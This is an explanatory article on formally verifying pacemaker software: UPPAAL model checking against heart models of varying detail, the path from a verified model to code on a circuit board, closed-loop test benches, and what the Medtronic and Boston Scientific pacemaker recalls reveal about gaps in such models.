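Deshpande and Udyavar (2021), in *Atrial tachycardia misinterpreted as ventricular high‐rate event*, describe a 66-year-old man whose pacemaker failed to switch modes because atrial beats fell into the blanking period. They shortened the period, and he had no symptoms afterwards. Shortening it carries a risk, because blanking keeps the pacemaker from counting a ventricular pulse as an atrial beat when the atrial lead picks it up.

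In a follow-up published in 2013, Jiang and colleagues found both faults again with more detailed heart models. They didn't have a detailed description of the Boston Scientific pacemaker's software, so they warned that the actual device might not have these faults. The model is the only evidence for the late pulse, but doctors have seen the hidden-beat failure in patients.

### What a recording leaves out

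Manufacturers mainly tested pacemakers by feeding them recorded heart signals and examining the output, according to a 2013 paper by Jiang and others about a heart simulator on a chip. Srivathsan's lecture slides, *Automata for Real-time Systems*, reproduce the paper's opening. In this kind of testing, called open-loop testing, the pacemaker's output has no effect on the heart signals it receives.

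With some luck, a tester could find the late pulse in a recording. The atrial beat that returns the device to DDD has to fall in the last 150 ms before a ventricular pulse is due. If the device is pacing the ventricle every 1,000 ms and the atrial beat comes at a random moment, the chance of this is about 15%. The tester would then have to notice a delay that averages only 75 ms.

The hidden beat is harder to catch because a recording can break the pattern that causes it. Suppose the tester uses a recording of the same fast atrium, made without a pacemaker, in which the ventricle beats by itself every 600 ms, including at 710 ms. In a patient with the device, that beat would not occur. The pulse at 400 ms would make the ventricle contract, and in the model the ventricle then waits at least 500 ms before beating by itself, so the next pulse would come first. But the recording still plays the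 beat at 710 ms. The device senses it and cancels the pulse due at 800 ms, so there is no blanking when the atrium beats at 820 ms. The device then measures an interval of 200 ms and counts it as fast, and the tester sees the counter start to climb as it should.

Closed-loop verification avoids this because each pulse changes what the heart model can do next. This feedback matters even more for pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, in which the pulse causes the next atrial signal.

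### Where exhaustive search runs out

UPPAAL can search all timings because it works with whole groups of clock values at once, as pyudbm's *Symbolic States and Zones* explains. This method limits how the model can use its clocks. The model can reset a clock or compare it with a fixed whole number, but it cannot save a reading for later.

Some pacemaker algorithms need to compare one measured interval with another. To recognise pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, Boston Scientific's algorithm measures the time from a ventricular pulse to the next atrial signal, then checks whether later intervals stay within 32 ms of the first. Jiang and colleagues had to replace this with a comparison against a fixed range, so they verified a simplified algorithm. UPPAAL's statistical mode accepts much richer expressions, according to its documentation, but it draws statistics from simulations and so doesn't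 guarantee a result for every run.

The bigger obstacle is the number of states. A state consists of the position of every automaton and the value of every variable, so each new variable can multiply the total. Ten variables with ten values each allow ten billion combinations. This growth is called state explosion, and it is much worse in commercial software than in a model with five timers.

In a master's thesis, Wiggelinkhuizen (2007), in *Feasibility of formal model checking in the Vitatron environment*, applied model checking to the firmware design of the DA+, a pacemaker from Medtronic's Vitatron organisation. One of the requirements was that ventricular contractions must be more than 310 ms apart. Most of the work used a tool called mCRL2, with time advancing in steps of 5 ms. Instead of letting the atrium beat at any moment, Wiggelinkhuizen gave it a short list of rates to choose from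 after each beat:

| Atrial rates allowed (per minute) | States | 310 ms requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 180 | 3.9 million | holds |
| 40, 80, 120 | 24.5 million | holds |
| 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 43.8 million | holds |
| 140, 180 | 116.7 million | not checked |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 476.5 million | not checked |
| 40, 60, 100, 140, 180 | over 1 billion when stopped | not checked |

The last attempt ran for more than a week on a machine with 128 GB of memory before Wiggelinkhuizen stopped it. For the rates 40, 80 and 120, UPPAAL needed about 14 days to check the 310 ms requirement, while mCRL2 needed about one day, even though the UPPAAL model was slightly simpler.

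Two heart rates can produce 3.9 million states or 116.7 million, so the number of rates alone does not explain the table. Wiggelinkhuizen explains that the firmware stores the recent heart rate and adjusts it only gradually. A jump from 80 to 180 is too sudden for it to follow, so the stored rate stays at 80 and few new states arise. When the rates are closer together, the stored rate can take many values, and each leads to different pacing decisions. The basic model by Jiang and colleagues does not store a recent rate, and its clocks restart in every cycle, which is a large part of why it can handle a heart that beats at any moment.

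Checking one part of the firmware worked much better. Wiggelinkhuizen isolated the processes that determine whether an atrial signal is a natural beat or has travelled backwards from the ventricle. Vitatron already knew that this part could deadlock, meaning it could reach a state from which it could not continue. The company had corrected the fault, including in pacemakers already implanted in patients. Wiggelinkhuizen replaced the rest of the firmware with simple processes that could send inputs in almost any order. This model had fewer than a million states, and mCRL2 found the deadlock in about four minutes.

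The check could easily have missed the deadlock, which requires an atrial signal within 150 ms of a ventricular pulse. By default the DA+ blanks the atrial lead for those 150 ms, but a cardiologist can shorten the period to 50 ms. When Wiggelinkhuizen added the default blanking to the model, the realistic deadlock disappeared. The only deadlocks left required at least three ventricular pulses in a row with no atrial event between them, which the complete firmware is very unlikely to produce. The thesis points out that someone who had started with the default setting would have dismissed these deadlocks and wrongly concluded that the design was correct.

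The 2012 study has the same weakness, because it covers only one combination of settings. In the 2013 follow-up, Jiang and colleagues checked all 8,000 combinations they counted. That is a great improvement, but Boston Scientific's 2007 specification allows at least 50 million.

Exhaustive checking therefore requires logic small enough to search completely. Five timers and a mode switch are small enough for a given group of settings, but the DA+ firmware could be searched completely only for a few heart rates or one part at a time.

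## Choosing a heart model and finding what it leaves out

Even an exhaustive search misses a hazard that the heart model cannot produce. This happened in 2012, when Jiang and colleagues used UPPAAL to look for endless loop tachycardia, the form of pacemaker-mediated tachycardia in which ventricular pulses keep travelling backwards to the atrium. Their first search found nothing, although cardiologists already knew the condition well and manufacturers had built algorithms against it into their pacemakers.

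### How the search missed a known hazard

In some patients the AV node also carries signals upwards, from the ventricles to the atria. The pacemaker carries signals the other way, so the two form a loop, and a single early beat in the ventricle can send a signal round it.

With the 2012 study's settings, a pulse at 0 ms that reaches the atrium at 200 ms leads to another pulse at 400 ms, when the URI ends, and the cycle repeats at 150 beats a minute. The loop can continue whenever the backward delay is longer than the PVARP. Each cycle lasts as long as the URI or the backward delay plus the AVI, whichever is longer.

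Jiang and colleagues first restricted the random heart so that neither chamber would beat on its own at intervals shorter than 400 ms. The heart alone then could not cause a rate at the upper limit. They used UPPAAL to check for an endless run in which a sensed atrial beat follows every ventricular pulse and the ventricular rate never drops below the upper limit. It found none.

This result was due to a flaw in the heart model, but someone who had never heard of endless loop tachycardia could have mistaken it for a proof that the device was safe. The model's two chambers were unconnected, so a pulse in the ventricle had no effect on the atrium. Every natural atrial beat had to come from the atrium's own timer, and the restriction kept that timer above 400 ms. The restriction therefore ruled out the backward signals as well as fast atria.

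They then added an automaton for conduction between the chambers. It can activate the ventricle after an atrial beat and the atrium after a ventricular beat, with a delay that the model leaves open. The original random heart is a special case of the new one. With this automaton added, UPPAAL found the loop.

Boston Scientific's algorithm checks for a steady delay between pulse and atrial signal only while the ventricular rate is at the upper limit. According to the 2012 study, after 16 repeats the device lengthens the PVARP to 500 ms for one cycle. In the example, the backward signal at 200 ms then falls inside the PVARP and starts no timer, so no pulse comes at 400 ms and the loop breaks. The simplified version in the model acts after eight repeats, or 3.2 seconds at this rate. Jiang and colleagues ran the search again with the algorithm on, and UPPAAL found no endless loop. This second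 negative result is much stronger evidence than the first because the same heart model had just produced the loop with the algorithm off.

The property covers only loops that never break, so the result doesn't rule out a run in which another early beat restarts the loop after every correction. It also covers only loops at the upper rate. If the backward delay were 300 ms, each lap would last 450 ms and the heart would beat 133 times a minute. Because that rate is below the limit, the algorithm would never start counting and the search would ignore the run.

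### False alarms and missed hazards

A heart model that allows behavior no real heart shows leads to false alarms, which a person has to review. Leaving out behavior that occurs in real hearts is worse, because it leads to missed hazards and nothing in the output points to them. Adding physiological detail usually reduces the false alarms, but each detail is also an assumption about hearts that may not hold for some patients.

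In their 2013 follow-up, Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by building a series of heart models, from very detailed to very general:

| Model | Parts | Detail given up at this step |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | a node for every piece of heart tissue | none |
| H1 | atrium, AV node and ventricle, joined by two paths | the tissue in between, except for its delay |
| H2 | the same | the difference between partly and fully recovered tissue |
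| H3 | atrium and ventricle, joined by one path | recovery time; the path may carry or drop any signal |
| H4 | atrium and ventricle | conduction between the chambers |

H0 is only a starting point, because nobody could determine how all the pieces of tissue connect. H1 drew on a clinical procedure in which doctors place electrodes in the heart and measure how long signals take to travel between them. H4 is the random heart.

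Each model has to be able to do everything the one before it can do. Formally, this is timed simulation, which means that the general model can match every wait and every event in the detailed model, and the two can continue to match from there. If H3 simulates H2, any rule that holds in every run with H3 also holds in every run with H2. H3 may also allow behavior that H2 does not, so a counterexample found with H3 may be impossible in H2. No automatic method checks timed simulation between two such models. The researchers wrote out the proof for the step from H2 to H3 and state that the other steps work similarly.

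A check starts with H4. If the property holds there, as the two rate limits do for the basic pacemaker, the check is finished. If UPPAAL returns a counterexample, a person replays it in a more detailed model. The run is spurious if it turns out to be impossible. Jiang and colleagues call it ambiguous if it is possible but has several explanations, only one of which is the hazard in question. In both cases they repeat the check with the more detailed model.

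With no restriction on the atrium, H4 produced the endless-loop pattern immediately, because its atrium can beat at any moment. When the run was replayed in H3, it had two possible explanations. Either the atrium was beating fast by itself and the device was following it, or the ventricular pulses were travelling backwards. H4 does not distinguish between them. In H3 the researchers could slow the atrium's own beats without affecting the backward signals, which left only the loop.

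The search for rapid pacing caused by a fast atrium first returned a spurious run. In H3, every atrial beat travelled down the natural path, so the ventricle beat rapidly without pacing. In H2, the AV node is still recovering from the first signal when the second arrives, so it blocks the second and the run cannot continue. A new check with H2 returned the real hazard, in which the pacemaker paces the ventricle after every atrial beat.

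Refinement removes false alarms well but does much less about missed hazards, because it begins when the checker returns a counterexample, and a missed hazard never produces one. H4 avoids the problem by allowing everything, but the interesting properties need H3 or H2, usually with restrictions. For example, the proof that the algorithm ends the loop assumes an atrium that doesn't race by itself, so it doesn't cover a patient who has both the loop and a racing atrium. H1 also assumes that the tissue it leaves out never fires by itself before its neighbours do. A diseased spot in the middle of a path could break that assumption. Jiang and colleagues chose the models, refined them and judged the counterexamples by hand, "using physiological reasoning".

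### Adding probabilities and voltages

Chen, Diciolla and colleagues at the University of Oxford argue in *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers* that the random heart is too simple, because it allows extremely irregular rhythms that no heart would produce. For more realistic behavior, they replaced it with a generator of artificial electrocardiograms (ECGs), the voltage traces that electrodes record on the chest. The generator builds each beat out of bell-shaped curves. Working in steps of 2 ms, their program marks an atrial beat where the atrial wave begins and a ventricular beat where the ventricular wave begins.

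When the simulated heart beat 43 times a minute, the pacemaker raised the rate to 69. It added no pulses to a normal or a fast heart. The group then let the heart switch at random between normal, slow and fast rhythms, and calculated the probability that every minute contained 60 to 100 beats:

| Stretches of rhythm | Without pacemaker | With pacemaker | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.4% | 63.2% | 27 seconds |
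| 6 | 23.6% | 54.2% | 19 minutes |
| 9 | 17.2% | 46.4% | nearly 17 hours |

The time grows so quickly because the program goes through every sequence of rhythms, and each extra stretch triples their number.

These percentages depend heavily on the simulated heart, so they are limited evidence about the pacemaker. The heart's rhythm starts out normal with probability 0.4, slow with 0.3 and fast with 0.3. After each switch, it is normal with probability 0.9, slow with 0.05 and fast with 0.05. Without a pacemaker, the table's figure for nine stretches is the probability that all nine are normal, which is 0.4 × 0.9⁸ = 17.2%. With a pacemaker, slow stretches count as good too, which gives 0.7 × 0.95⁸ = 46.4%. The simulation was needed to establish that the device corrects slow rhythms and leaves fast ones alone. The rest comes from probabilities that the researchers picked for the experiment,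 though they note that one could learn the switching probabilities from a patient's data.

The ECG heart also lacks the conduction structure that the repaired 2012 model had, so it cannot show pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, as Chen, Diciolla and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Quantitative verification of implantable cardiac pacemakers over hybrid heart models*. Their second model is a network of heart cells, each a hybrid automaton whose voltage rises and falls as in a real cell. Signals take time to pass from one cell to the next. They check this model by simulating it in small time steps, so the results are approximate.

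Jiang's group argues in the 2013 paper that modelling the voltages adds a great deal of complexity and little benefit, because a pacemaker uses only the timing of the signals it senses. This seems right for questions about timers but is less convincing for questions about sensing, because a device detects a beat only if the voltage crosses a threshold, and noise can hide a weak signal. When the Oxford group made its simulated pacemaker miss natural beats at random, the device was more likely to drive a normal heart too fast. A model that represents beats as discrete events can include missed beats but not explain when they happen.

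Researchers also disagree about what the Oxford cell network covers. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that it carries signals only forwards and that a later model from Auckland added the backward direction. Chen and colleagues nevertheless list correcting pacemaker-mediated tachycardia among their checks. Both could be right, because the term also includes cases where the pacemaker follows a fast atrium, which require no backward conduction.

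Exact verification of such a network has so far failed on anything close to a whole heart. Pinisetty and colleagues report that SpaceEx, a model checker for hybrid automata, could handle a conduction system of at most 16 cells. In the paper they cite, *Hybrid Automata Model of the Heart for Formal Verification of Pacemakers*, Andalam, Malik and colleagues (2017) built a heart model with 33 nodes and more than 100 automata, but completed the analysis only for the voltage of a single cell. On the whole heart, SpaceEx ran out of memory in three minutes on a computer with 16 GB. Roop worked on both papers, so the figure of 16 may come from other experiments, but the published result is for one cell.

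To get a model the tool would accept, Andalam and colleagues had to replace a curved function in the cell model with a straight line and give every path the same fixed delay. They did not study how the straight line affects the heart's behaviour. Adding detail can therefore reduce generality in two ways, because the model covers fewer hearts and the tool accepts only a simplified version of it.

### Fitting the heart to a patient

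Pacemakers that adapt their rate to the patient's activity need a heart model that responds to exercise, and this response differs a lot between people. In *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers*, Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska (2017) fitted heart models to the ECGs of three people, measuring most of the delays directly on the traces. Two properties of the AV node don't show on the traces, so a program searched for the values that made the artificial ECG most similar to the real one.

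Their pacemaker paces only the ventricle and uses two sensors. One is an accelerometer, which reacts quickly to movement but is imprecise. The other measures the QT interval, the time the ventricles take to activate and recover electrically, which shortens under physical or mental stress.

The QT sensor makes a different kind of endless loop possible. Suppose the accelerometer wrongly registers movement and the device speeds up. Faster pacing shortens the QT interval, the device treats the shorter interval as a sign of exertion, and it speeds up again. Paoletti and colleagues simulated a 30-second accelerometer fault in a device that did not cross-check its sensors. Over the next 90 seconds, tachycardia was 18% to 59% more likely when the QT intervals came from the simulated heart than when they came from a recording, which cannot react to pacing. The loop stopped when the device cross-checked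 its sensors.

These figures come from statistical model checking, so they are estimates from random simulations, which can easily miss a rare sequence of events.

The fitted heart models are also only partly specific to each person. Their delays came from the person, but for most experiments the researchers added disease from a general description. They gave all three models a blocked AV node and a chaotic atrial rhythm, including the one fitted to a person with a healthy ECG.

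To represent more people, Paoletti and colleagues pooled the measurements of ten patients into a virtual population. The pooled model can combine one patient's conduction delay with another's recovery time, so it includes hearts that none of the ten has. This makes it more general than the individual models but also vaguer, closer to the random heart. In the pooled model the device paced more than 90% of beats however well the AV node conducted, whereas in the individual models it paced less when conduction was better. Ten patients is also a small sample. If 10% of patients have an unusual feature, a random group of ten will include none of them about 35% of the time.

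A cardiac digital twin is a model of one patient's heart that engineers keep adjusting to new measurements. The adjustments matter because, as Pinisetty and colleagues stress, the heart changes and different arrhythmias can come and go at random. A proof about a model fitted last year covers the patient's heart as it was then. If the model changes every week, someone has to repeat the proof every week or prove the property in advance for a range of parameters.

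### How to tell whether a heart model is good

The most obvious test of a heart model is to compare its output with recordings. Paoletti and colleagues compared their artificial ECGs with recorded ones, and the times between peaks matched well. One wave had the wrong shape, but the device model uses only the timing. They also generated 100 artificial accelerometer signals from each of 100 recordings, and 93% of these signals received the same activity level as the original recording.

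However, agreement with a recording shows only that the model can reproduce the behavior of an unpaced heart. For a pacemaker, what matters most is how the heart responds to a pulse. The criteria for a useful heart model in Yip, Andalam and colleagues (2016) include predicting how the heart responds to a particular pacemaker setting, and being cheaper and faster to use than a clinical trial. A fair test would therefore pace a real heart at chosen moments, as doctors do when they examine a patient with electrodes, and compare the response with the model's prediction.

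Some published validation is much weaker than that. Kwiatkowska and Mereacre, in *Automated Verification of Quantitative Properties of Cardiac Pacemaker Software*, validate the Oxford cell model by showing that it can be combined with a pacemaker model to check safety properties. This shows that the model is usable, but a wrong model can be just as usable. Andalam and colleagues say that the literature doesn't discuss the step from over two trillion heart cells to 33 nodes.

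Before relying on a heart model, engineers can also test it against a known hazard by removing the algorithm that protects against that hazard from the device and checking whether the hazard appears. The 2012 random heart failed this test for the endless loop, and the researchers learned from the failure which part of the model was missing. Every heart model for pacemakers should have to pass such tests for a published list of hazards. The tests are easy to run, and a failure is easy to interpret. Passing them is little evidence that the model can reproduce hazards that are not on the list.

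### If the heart model is a neural network

Instead of writing automata, engineers could train a network on recordings to predict the next atrial and ventricular beats from the recent ones. The main difficulty is that a model can fit its data well and still predict poorly outside their range, and a safety check mostly concerns behavior outside the usual range. Paoletti and colleagues found this in a much simpler case of learning from heart data. The device they studied needs a formula that turns a QT interval into a heart rate, so they tried five standard formulas and a program that searches for its own. The program's formulas fitted the data best, but only two of the standard ones, the hyperbolic and the exponential, made satisfactory predictions outside the range of the data.

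A proof of H ∥ P ⊨ φ with a network as H would show that the pacemaker is safe with that network in place of a heart, but we would lose the reason for applying the result to patients. The random heart covers every real heart because it allows every sequence of beats. Training makes a network's errors small on average over the recordings, which is a much weaker relation than timed simulation because it doesn't ensure that the network can match everything a real heart does.

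Engineers could restore some generality by widening the predictions. Suppose the network predicts that a ventricular pulse will reach the atrium after 200 ms, and its largest error on recordings kept for testing was 40 ms. The heart model could then allow any delay from 160 to 240 ms. With Boston Scientific's nominal PVARP of 250 ms, every backward signal in this model falls inside the PVARP, so a checker could prove that the endless loop never starts. But the 40 ms was measured on a sample of patients, and the proof is only as reliable as that sample. A patient with a delay of 260 ms could still develop the loop.

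Widening doesn't help if the network has never learned that an event can happen. Suppose nobody in the recordings had backward conduction, or nobody had a pacemaker. The network would probably predict no atrial beat after a ventricular pulse, so there would be no beat to put a 40 ms margin around. A pacing program trained in such a simulator would never encounter the loop either. The 2012 model had the same gap, but the researchers could see that two of its automata had no connection between them and work out what to add. A network doesn't have separate, labeled parts that engineers can inspect for a missing connection, so they would have to test its behavior, for example by pacing the simulated ventricle at many different moments and watching for any response in the atrium.

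One advantage of learned heart models is that they might reproduce physiology that appears in recordings but that no modeller thought of. That makes them promising for finding hazards, because a cardiologist can examine each suspicious run and judge whether it could occur in a person. But they are a poor substitute for a general model with a few well-understood restrictions when the goal is to prove that a hazard is absent.

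Jiang and colleagues could repair their heart model only because they knew that the first negative result had to be wrong and that the model was missing backward conduction. Verification with a heart model depends on someone already knowing which physiology matters.

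## From a verified model to an implanted device

In the formula H ∥ P ⊨ φ, the pacemaker P is a model, just as the heart H is. A patient receives a metal case containing a battery, a processor and compiled code, and a proof about five automata applies to that device only if it behaves like them. In *Safety-Critical Medical Device Development Using the UPP2SF Model*, Pajic, Jiang and colleagues (2014) took the University of Pennsylvania's model most of the way to an implantable device. They translated it into a second kind of model, generated code from that, and ran the code on a circuit board.

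### From many runs to one

In an UPPAAL model, a transition may happen at any moment while its condition is true, and if two are possible, either may come first. A program has to fix both the timing and the order. The team's translation tool, UPP2SF, does this by converting the model into a chart in Stateflow, a commercial tool for drawing and simulating state machines. Stateflow takes each transition as soon as its condition is true and works through the parts of a chart in a fixed order.

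The pacemaker chart runs once per millisecond. Pajic and colleagues proved that it misses nothing between runs, provided no condition in the model requires a clock to be strictly greater than some number. A condition such as "at least 850 ms" first becomes true at exactly 850 ms, so a program that always acts as early as possible acts on a whole millisecond. This reasoning doesn't apply to "more than 850 ms", because there is no earliest time at which that condition is true.

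Within each millisecond, the chart rechecks its parts until nothing more can happen, because an event in one part can trigger another. An earlier Stateflow pacemaker, which the group had drawn by hand, made only one pass and always checked the AVI part before the URI part, so the pulse came one step late when the URI ended. That chart violated several of the requirements.

The translated chart follows one of the runs that UPPAAL has already searched. If no run leaves more than 1,000 ms between ventricular events, this one doesn't either, so the rate limits carry over. However, the argument depends on how Stateflow works, which has no official mathematical definition. Pajic and colleagues wrote their own definition for the few features their tool uses, and they acknowledge that a full formal proof is not possible. mLAB, the Pennsylvania laboratory behind this work, also said in answering questions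 from the Pacemaker Challenge community that the tool needed some manual effort.

Less obviously, the argument covers only the chart with the heart model still inside. In that chart, the heart no longer beats at random times. It too acts as early as possible, so it always beats after the shortest wait its bounds allow. To get a usable pacemaker, the team replaced the heart with input signals. The guarantee probably still holds, because the random heart in UPPAAL could have beaten whenever a signal might arrive, but the team checked the separated chart by testing it.

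### Running on a real processor

A commercial code generator turned the chart into C code, and the team ran it on a development board with a small Texas Instruments processor. The compiled code takes up 2,536 bytes, and its data takes up another 180. Commercial pacemakers have over 80,000 lines of code, according to the same paper.

UPPAAL assumes that transitions take no time, but on the board, all the work for one millisecond has to finish before the next begins. To find the maximum amount of work, Pajic and colleagues added a counter to the UPPAAL model and proved that the chart never restarts more than five times in a millisecond, so it makes at most six passes. The limit fell to five when they took into account that the code always handles ventricular signals before atrial ones. The difference could matter with the processor at 4 MHz, where the shortest run, a single pass, took 168 microseconds.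 Six passes of that length would slightly overrun the millisecond, while five would take 838 microseconds. The longest measured run took 738 microseconds at 4 MHz and 370 at 8 MHz.

The board also registers heartbeats late. A beat sets a flag, and the program reads the flag at the start of the next millisecond. The team accounted for this delay by adding up to 1 ms to the input delays in the UPPAAL model and rechecking the safety properties. This is the best way to handle a hardware effect, because the new proof covers it.

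For the remaining effects, they relied on conformance testing, which compares a device's outputs with what the model prescribes for the same inputs. They wrote 13 requirements and sent signals to the board within 80 microseconds before and after each time limit. The board failed seven of them. In one case, a beat should have registered at once but could take up to 1.232 ms. The board passed all five requirements that forbid an event before a certain time, which makes sense because lateness rarely breaks such a requirement. With a tolerance of 4 ms, based on Boston Scientific's specification, the board passed all 13.

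No patient would notice a pulse that comes 4 ms late. But the theorem that UPPAAL proved, with its limit of exactly 1,000 ms, is false for the board, and the evidence for the looser limit comes mainly from tests at chosen moments. The guarantee changes at each step:

| Step | What holds | What this relies on |
|---|---|---|
| UPPAAL model | the rules, in every run | the heart model and the written rules |
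| Stateflow chart with the heart | the rules, in the one run it follows | the team's own definition of Stateflow |
| Stateflow chart without the heart | the rules, in tests | the choice of tests |
| C code | the behaviour of the chart | the code generator and the compiler |
| Circuit board | the rules to within 4 ms, in tests | the choice of tests; finishing each step within 1 ms |

### A test bench with a simulated heart

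Researchers cannot repeat these steps for a commercial pacemaker because manufacturers keep the source code secret. They can only send it signals and observe its pulses. *Model-based Closed-loop Testing of Implantable Pacemakers* (Jiang, Pajic and Mangharam, 2011) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not review device software before approval either. Manufacturers documented their code inspections, automated code analysis and tests, and most of the tests were open-loop.

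The Pennsylvania group's alternative combines a heart model that reacts to the pacemaker with small programs, called monitors, that raise an alarm when the pair breaks a requirement. A monitor can read the state of the simulated tissue, information a real device doesn't have. For example, the highest-priority requirement is that no pulse may reach the ventricle while it is still recovering from a beat, and the monitor checks this against the tissue's state rather than the device's VRP timer. In simulations with a blocked AV node, the monitors detected that a pacemaker in AAI mode failed to maintain the ventricular rate, while a DDD pacemaker passed.

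A real pacemaker needs voltages on its leads in real time. The group calls the version of the heart model that supplies them *Heart-on-a-chip*. It runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular task. *Demo abstract* (Sarode, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2012) describes how software automatically translates the Simulink heart into a circuit description for the chip. The underlying model has 32 pieces of tissue and 33 paths between them. It calculates the voltage at each electrode by adding up the activity on neighbouring paths, giving closer paths more weight. When the pacemaker delivers a pulse, the simulated tissue responds and the next voltages change.

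*Heart-on-a-Chip* (2014) describes tests of a commercial pacemaker in this closed loop, with endless loop tachycardia as the case study. mLAB says the platform works with devices from Boston Scientific, Medtronic and St. Jude. The tests also need a reference model to determine which pulses are correct. According to *Framework for Closed-Loop Testing of Implantable Cardiac Devices*, a project page from PRECISE, another Pennsylvania research centre, the team verified this model in UPPAAL before converting it to Stateflow.

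Such a test covers the compiler, the processor and the sensing circuits together, which no proof about the automata does. But it is slow, because a real pacemaker runs in real time. An hour of testing covers only an hour of heartbeats, so the test can easily miss a fault that only a rare coincidence triggers.

### The 2019 Medtronic recall

The Pennsylvania team modelled only the software that diagnoses the rhythm and decides when to pace. mLAB argues that safety protocols can isolate this software, so that the rest of the pacemaker "has little impact" on its safety. Two large recalls suggest this is too optimistic.

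Both recalls are evidence about what a timing model leaves out, but neither is a case of a failed proof. The public recall notices and the manufacturers' published letters do not mention formal verification of either device. Some of the pacemakers in the first recall carried the Vitatron brand. Wiggelinkhuizen had checked the firmware of Vitatron's DA+ in 2007, but the DA+ is not on the list of recalled models.

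In January 2019 Medtronic recalled dual-chamber pacemakers that could stop pacing. Health Canada's *Medtronic Adapta Pacing System (Adapta, Sensia, Attesta)* (2019) explains that the fault occurred when a particular combination of events happened while the device was processing a beat sensed in the atrium. The device then withheld all atrial and ventricular pulses until it sensed a ventricular beat, which might never happen in a patient whose ventricles don't beat by themselves. Doctors could not intervene from outside, because in this state the pacemaker did not respond to a programmer, a remote monitor or a magnet.

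Medtronic attributed this problem to a design change to an integrated circuit, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, which itself called the problem a software error. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall VERSA, Dual chamber pacemaker* (2019) lists the cause as "Component design/selection". Medtronic planned to correct it with a software update. Until then, it advised doctors to switch patients to modes that don't sense the atrium, in which the ventricles no longer follow the atria's natural beats.

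This fault cannot occur in the UPPAAL model because every AVI ends in a ventricular event. Pajic and colleagues also verified that their model never deadlocks. But the model treats sensing an atrial beat as instantaneous, so nothing else can happen while the device is processing the beat. The missing sensor delay in Sharma's simulated heart hid several bugs for much the same reason.

An exhaustive search of a model of the circuit might well have found this combination of events, so the fault is not evidence that model checking is the wrong tool. Testing would have been less likely to find it. MedTech Dive reports that Medtronic estimated that a device in a susceptible mode had a 2.8% chance per month of pausing for 1.5 seconds or longer. If a simulated heart produced the triggering events about as often as patients' hearts do, one pacemaker on a test bench would run for an average of about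 three years before its first such pause.

Patient complaints were not a good guide either. Medtronic knew of four pauses in two patients, and no deaths, among 156,957 devices sold. If only a tenth of those devices had been in use in a susceptible mode, Medtronic's estimate would imply more than 400 pauses a month. Either the estimate was much too high, or hardly anyone noticed or reported the pauses.

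### Safety Mode in the Accolade pacemakers

In the second case, Boston Scientific (2024) warned doctors in December 2024 about some of the pacemakers in its Accolade family. Differences in how workers had processed battery parts had left some batteries with an unexpected concentration of lithium salts, which could raise their internal resistance (impedance). The voltage of such a battery drops when the pacemaker draws a lot of power, as it does when it communicates by radio. If the voltage falls too low, the pacemaker resets. After three resets within 48 hours, it enters Safety Mode, which cannot be reversed, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*. The only remedy is surgery to replace the pacemaker.

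About 70% of these events happened in clinics while staff were reading data from the pacemaker, so the usual trigger was a routine check.

Safety Mode is a simple fallback mode that a device enters when it detects a fault. It paces in VVI at 72.5 pulses per minute with a strong pulse of 5 volts, and doctors cannot change any of its settings. The most dangerous setting for some patients is unipolar sensing. Pacemaker leads usually have two electrodes close together near the tip. Bipolar sensing measures the voltage between them, so it mostly picks up signals from the nearby heart muscle. Unipolar sensing measures the voltage between the lead tip and the pacemaker's case, which usually lies under the skin of the upper chest. It presumably suits a fallback because it needs only one working electrode on the lead. But it also picks up signals from the chest muscles, and Safety Mode responds to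 signals as small as 0.25 millivolts.

Suppose a patient with no heartbeat of their own tenses those muscles. The device mistakes the muscle signal for a ventricular beat, cancels the next pulse and restarts its 828 ms timer. If another muscle signal arrives before the timer runs out, the device cancels that pulse too, and the heart does not beat for as long as this continues. The lower rate formula still holds, because each muscle signal counts as a VS. Safety Mode can respond to noise by pacing without sensing (VOO), but Boston Scientific still warns that muscle signals can interrupt pacing. Doctors cannot reliably identify the vulnerable patients in advance by having them tense their muscles.

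Some patients are also at risk because they need the atria and ventricles to beat in sequence, which VVI doesn't provide. The pacing circuit also runs through the case, so pacing stops when a surgeon lifts the case out of the chest to replace it. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) cites a study by Caughron and colleagues in which 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode had major complications, including fainting, falls with injury, pauses in the heartbeat and death.

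The three-reset rule worked as its designers intended. It treats repeated resets as a sign that the device can no longer run its normal software. In these pacemakers, however, high-power radio sessions caused the voltage drops, and a device that avoided those sessions could have kept its normal settings for longer.

### Correcting the software, twice

Boston Scientific based its August 2025 update on this idea. Once a day, the new software sends radio bursts lasting milliseconds and measures how the battery responds. If the battery's impedance is elevated, it raises an alert. If impedance continues to rise, it turns off wandless telemetry, the long-range radio link, before the resets can lead to Safety Mode. This also disables remote monitoring, which is a safeguard, but entering Safety Mode would be worse.

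By September, Boston Scientific had found two unintended behaviours. The software stopped active radio sessions but not the brief automatic wake-ups that let a remote monitor connect, and these could still push a weak battery into Safety Mode, although less often. A magnet near the device could also distort the daily test, causing the software to turn off the link even though the battery was healthy. Neither problem affected sensing or pacing. FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* describes a third problem, in which the battery status could get stuck. The company found it internally, and nobody had reported it in a patient.

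Model checking would probably have helped with the wake-ups. A device with high impedance was not supposed to start any wandless communication, so a model that included every such operation would have returned an automatic wake-up as a counterexample. The magnet problem would have been harder to catch, because someone would have had to include magnets in the model of the environment, just as someone had to add backward conduction to the heart model.

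In March 2026 the company released a second update, which corrects these behaviours. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) also widened the recall to all Accolade devices with the larger, extended-life battery. Each of these has a 7.6% chance of needing early replacement because high impedance turns off its radio link. In those cases the device's life is about 11% shorter on average. Clinic staff can still communicate with the device by holding a wand over it, but some risk of Safety Mode remains there for patients who depend on their pacemaker, have no remote monitoring, and have an extended-life battery with three years or less remaining. The company is working on another update, which will also need regulators' approval.

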